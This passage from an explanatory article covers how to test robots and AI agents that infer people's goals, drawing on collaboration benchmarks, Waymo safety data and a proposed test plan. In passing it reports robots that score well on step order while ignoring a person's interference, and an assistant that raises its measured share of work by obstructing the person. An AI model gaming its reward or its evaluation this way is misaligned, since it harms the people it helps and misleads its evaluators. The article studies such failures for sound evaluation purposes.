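| Person and large language model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
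| Person and small model trained on the tasks | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

People succeeded almost as often with the robots as with a human partner, but they needed 13% more steps with the better robot than they did alone, and 40% more with the other. Chang and colleagues explain that people adapted to the robots' mistakes, which kept the success rate high. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers had removed any task that people failed to complete in six attempts.

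The 83.6% success rate from 2026 is a large improvement on the 73% that two AI agents managed in a similar setup in 2024. In both cases the simulator supplied perfect perception and movement, and another language model played the human. With learned skills and ordinary perception, the 2024 agents succeeded only 30% of the time. The 2026 study also found that telling the planners to predict their partner's next action lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons. When DeepSeek V3.2 had no information about its partner's state, this instruction lowered its success rate from 82% to 75%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that an agent sometimes left a job undone because it expected its partner to do it. This fits the earlier finding from driving that a prediction can be accurate without being useful.

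In HRIBench, when a person disrupted the task, the robots performed the steps in the correct order every time but still failed 90% of the tasks, because they often continued with the original plan after the person had interfered. Scoring only the order of steps would have given them full marks. Training on the benchmark's simulated interactions raised a real robot arm's successes from 3 in 30 trials to 13.

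Benchmarks for unprompted help are also limited by their labels for the right robot action. *Cognitive Action Reasoning for Proactive Robots from Human-Centered Multimodal Observations* (2026) points out that this labelling is inherently subjective, since it depends on urgency, social norms and risk. If two people agree on the right action only 80% of the time, a robot that matches one of them 80% of the time may already be as good as the other, so testers should first measure how often people agree.

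### What driving records can and cannot show

Driverless taxis have encountered far more people than any laboratory robot. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had, Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). This is strong evidence about the safety of the whole system in the places where it drove, although Waymo did the analysis itself.

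A lower injury-crash rate than human drivers' is much weaker evidence that driverless cars read people well than that they are safe. A driverless car doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone, and it can see in all directions. Suppose 15% of human drivers' injury crashes happen because they misread somebody. A car that avoided all the other crashes but misread people as often as humans do would still have 85% fewer injury crashes. Other drivers may also leave more room around a car with no one at the wheel.

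The injury-crash record also leaves out mistakes that hurt nobody. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Most drivers would have understood what the officers wanted. Waymo, which says no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued rides on city streets, according to the same Fortune report.

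The freeway incidents also depend on more than the cars' understanding of people. A car may fail to recognise a patrol car, recognise it but misjudge why it is there, or get both right but have no rule for what to do next. To tell these apart, a regulator would need the car's logged predictions and a record of what the people around it then did. With enough of these logs, the regulator could check calibration on real people, for example whether about 10% of the pedestrians to whom the car gave a 10% chance of stepping out did so. Counts of how often other drivers had to brake hard or swerve around the car would also help.

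### A test plan

The comparison should include the person working alone, a reactive robot that responds only to what the person has already done, and a robot that the tester has told the true goal. A skilled human helper is a useful fourth. The first two show whether inference is worth having, and the robot that knows the goal shows how much better inference could get:

share of possible gain = (result with inference − result with reactive robot) / (result with known goal − result with reactive robot)

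In the 2016 study by Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, a robot that inferred the person's goal saved 0.47 seconds compared with one that only reacted, and a robot that knew the goal saved 0.69 seconds, so inference captured about 68% of the possible gain. If knowing the goal hardly improves on reacting, the problem is something other than goal inference, often how well the robot handles objects. To separate such causes, Zhang and colleagues scored understanding, planning and execution separately in HEIR.

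All the robots then have to face the situations that designers tend to leave out:

| Situation | How to create it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted goal | ask someone to paint eggs | the robot grows more confident in a dish |
| Goal switch | hand the cook a new recipe halfway through | it keeps helping with the old dish, or changes its guess after every action |
| Unusual user | include children, people with a tremor, and people who test its limits | the average holds up while one group does badly |
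| No help needed | let someone tidy up or just sit | it acts anyway |
| Long use | leave it with one household for weeks, then change the routine | people start working around it, or it clings to the old routine |

Someone other than the robot's designers should write the test goals that are not on the robot's list. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) notes that existing systems that infer goals and then help need the full set of possible goals. If a designer thinks of an unusual goal for the test, it may therefore already be on the list.

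A robot's accuracy can rise over repeated trials because people adapt to it. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 adults each worked with a robot to find hidden objects in five to seven trials. The system's accuracy rose from 86.6% in each person's first three trials to 95.1% in the rest, while the success rate and the number of turns didn't change significantly. People may have learned how to give the robot input it could handle. A tester can check this by bringing in someone new. If accuracy drops back, the earlier participants had been adapting to the robot, and the tester should ask whether they minded.

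Sample size matters most for rare failures. Sixty independent trials without a failure are barely enough to show that a robot probably fails less than one time in 20. Sixty trials with only 12 people are weaker evidence, because each person's trials resemble one another. The tester should also decide which data to exclude before the trial starts, so that difficult users aren't dropped from the results afterwards.

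Some results that look like success can be signs of trouble. In the 2026 PARTNR study, the robot did more than half of the subtasks in every run, yet in most runs the simulated human was still working after the robot had finished. A robot can also raise its share of the work by getting in the person's way, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn of in connection with an assistant they rewarded only for its own building. Talking about the partner isn't evidence of understanding them either. When the PARTNR planners had to predict their partner, they mentioned the partner in 55–100% of their reasoning steps, up from 10–53%, but their success rate nearly always fell. A tester should therefore watch the person as closely as the robot, and count how often the person waits, repeats themselves or redoes something the robot has done.
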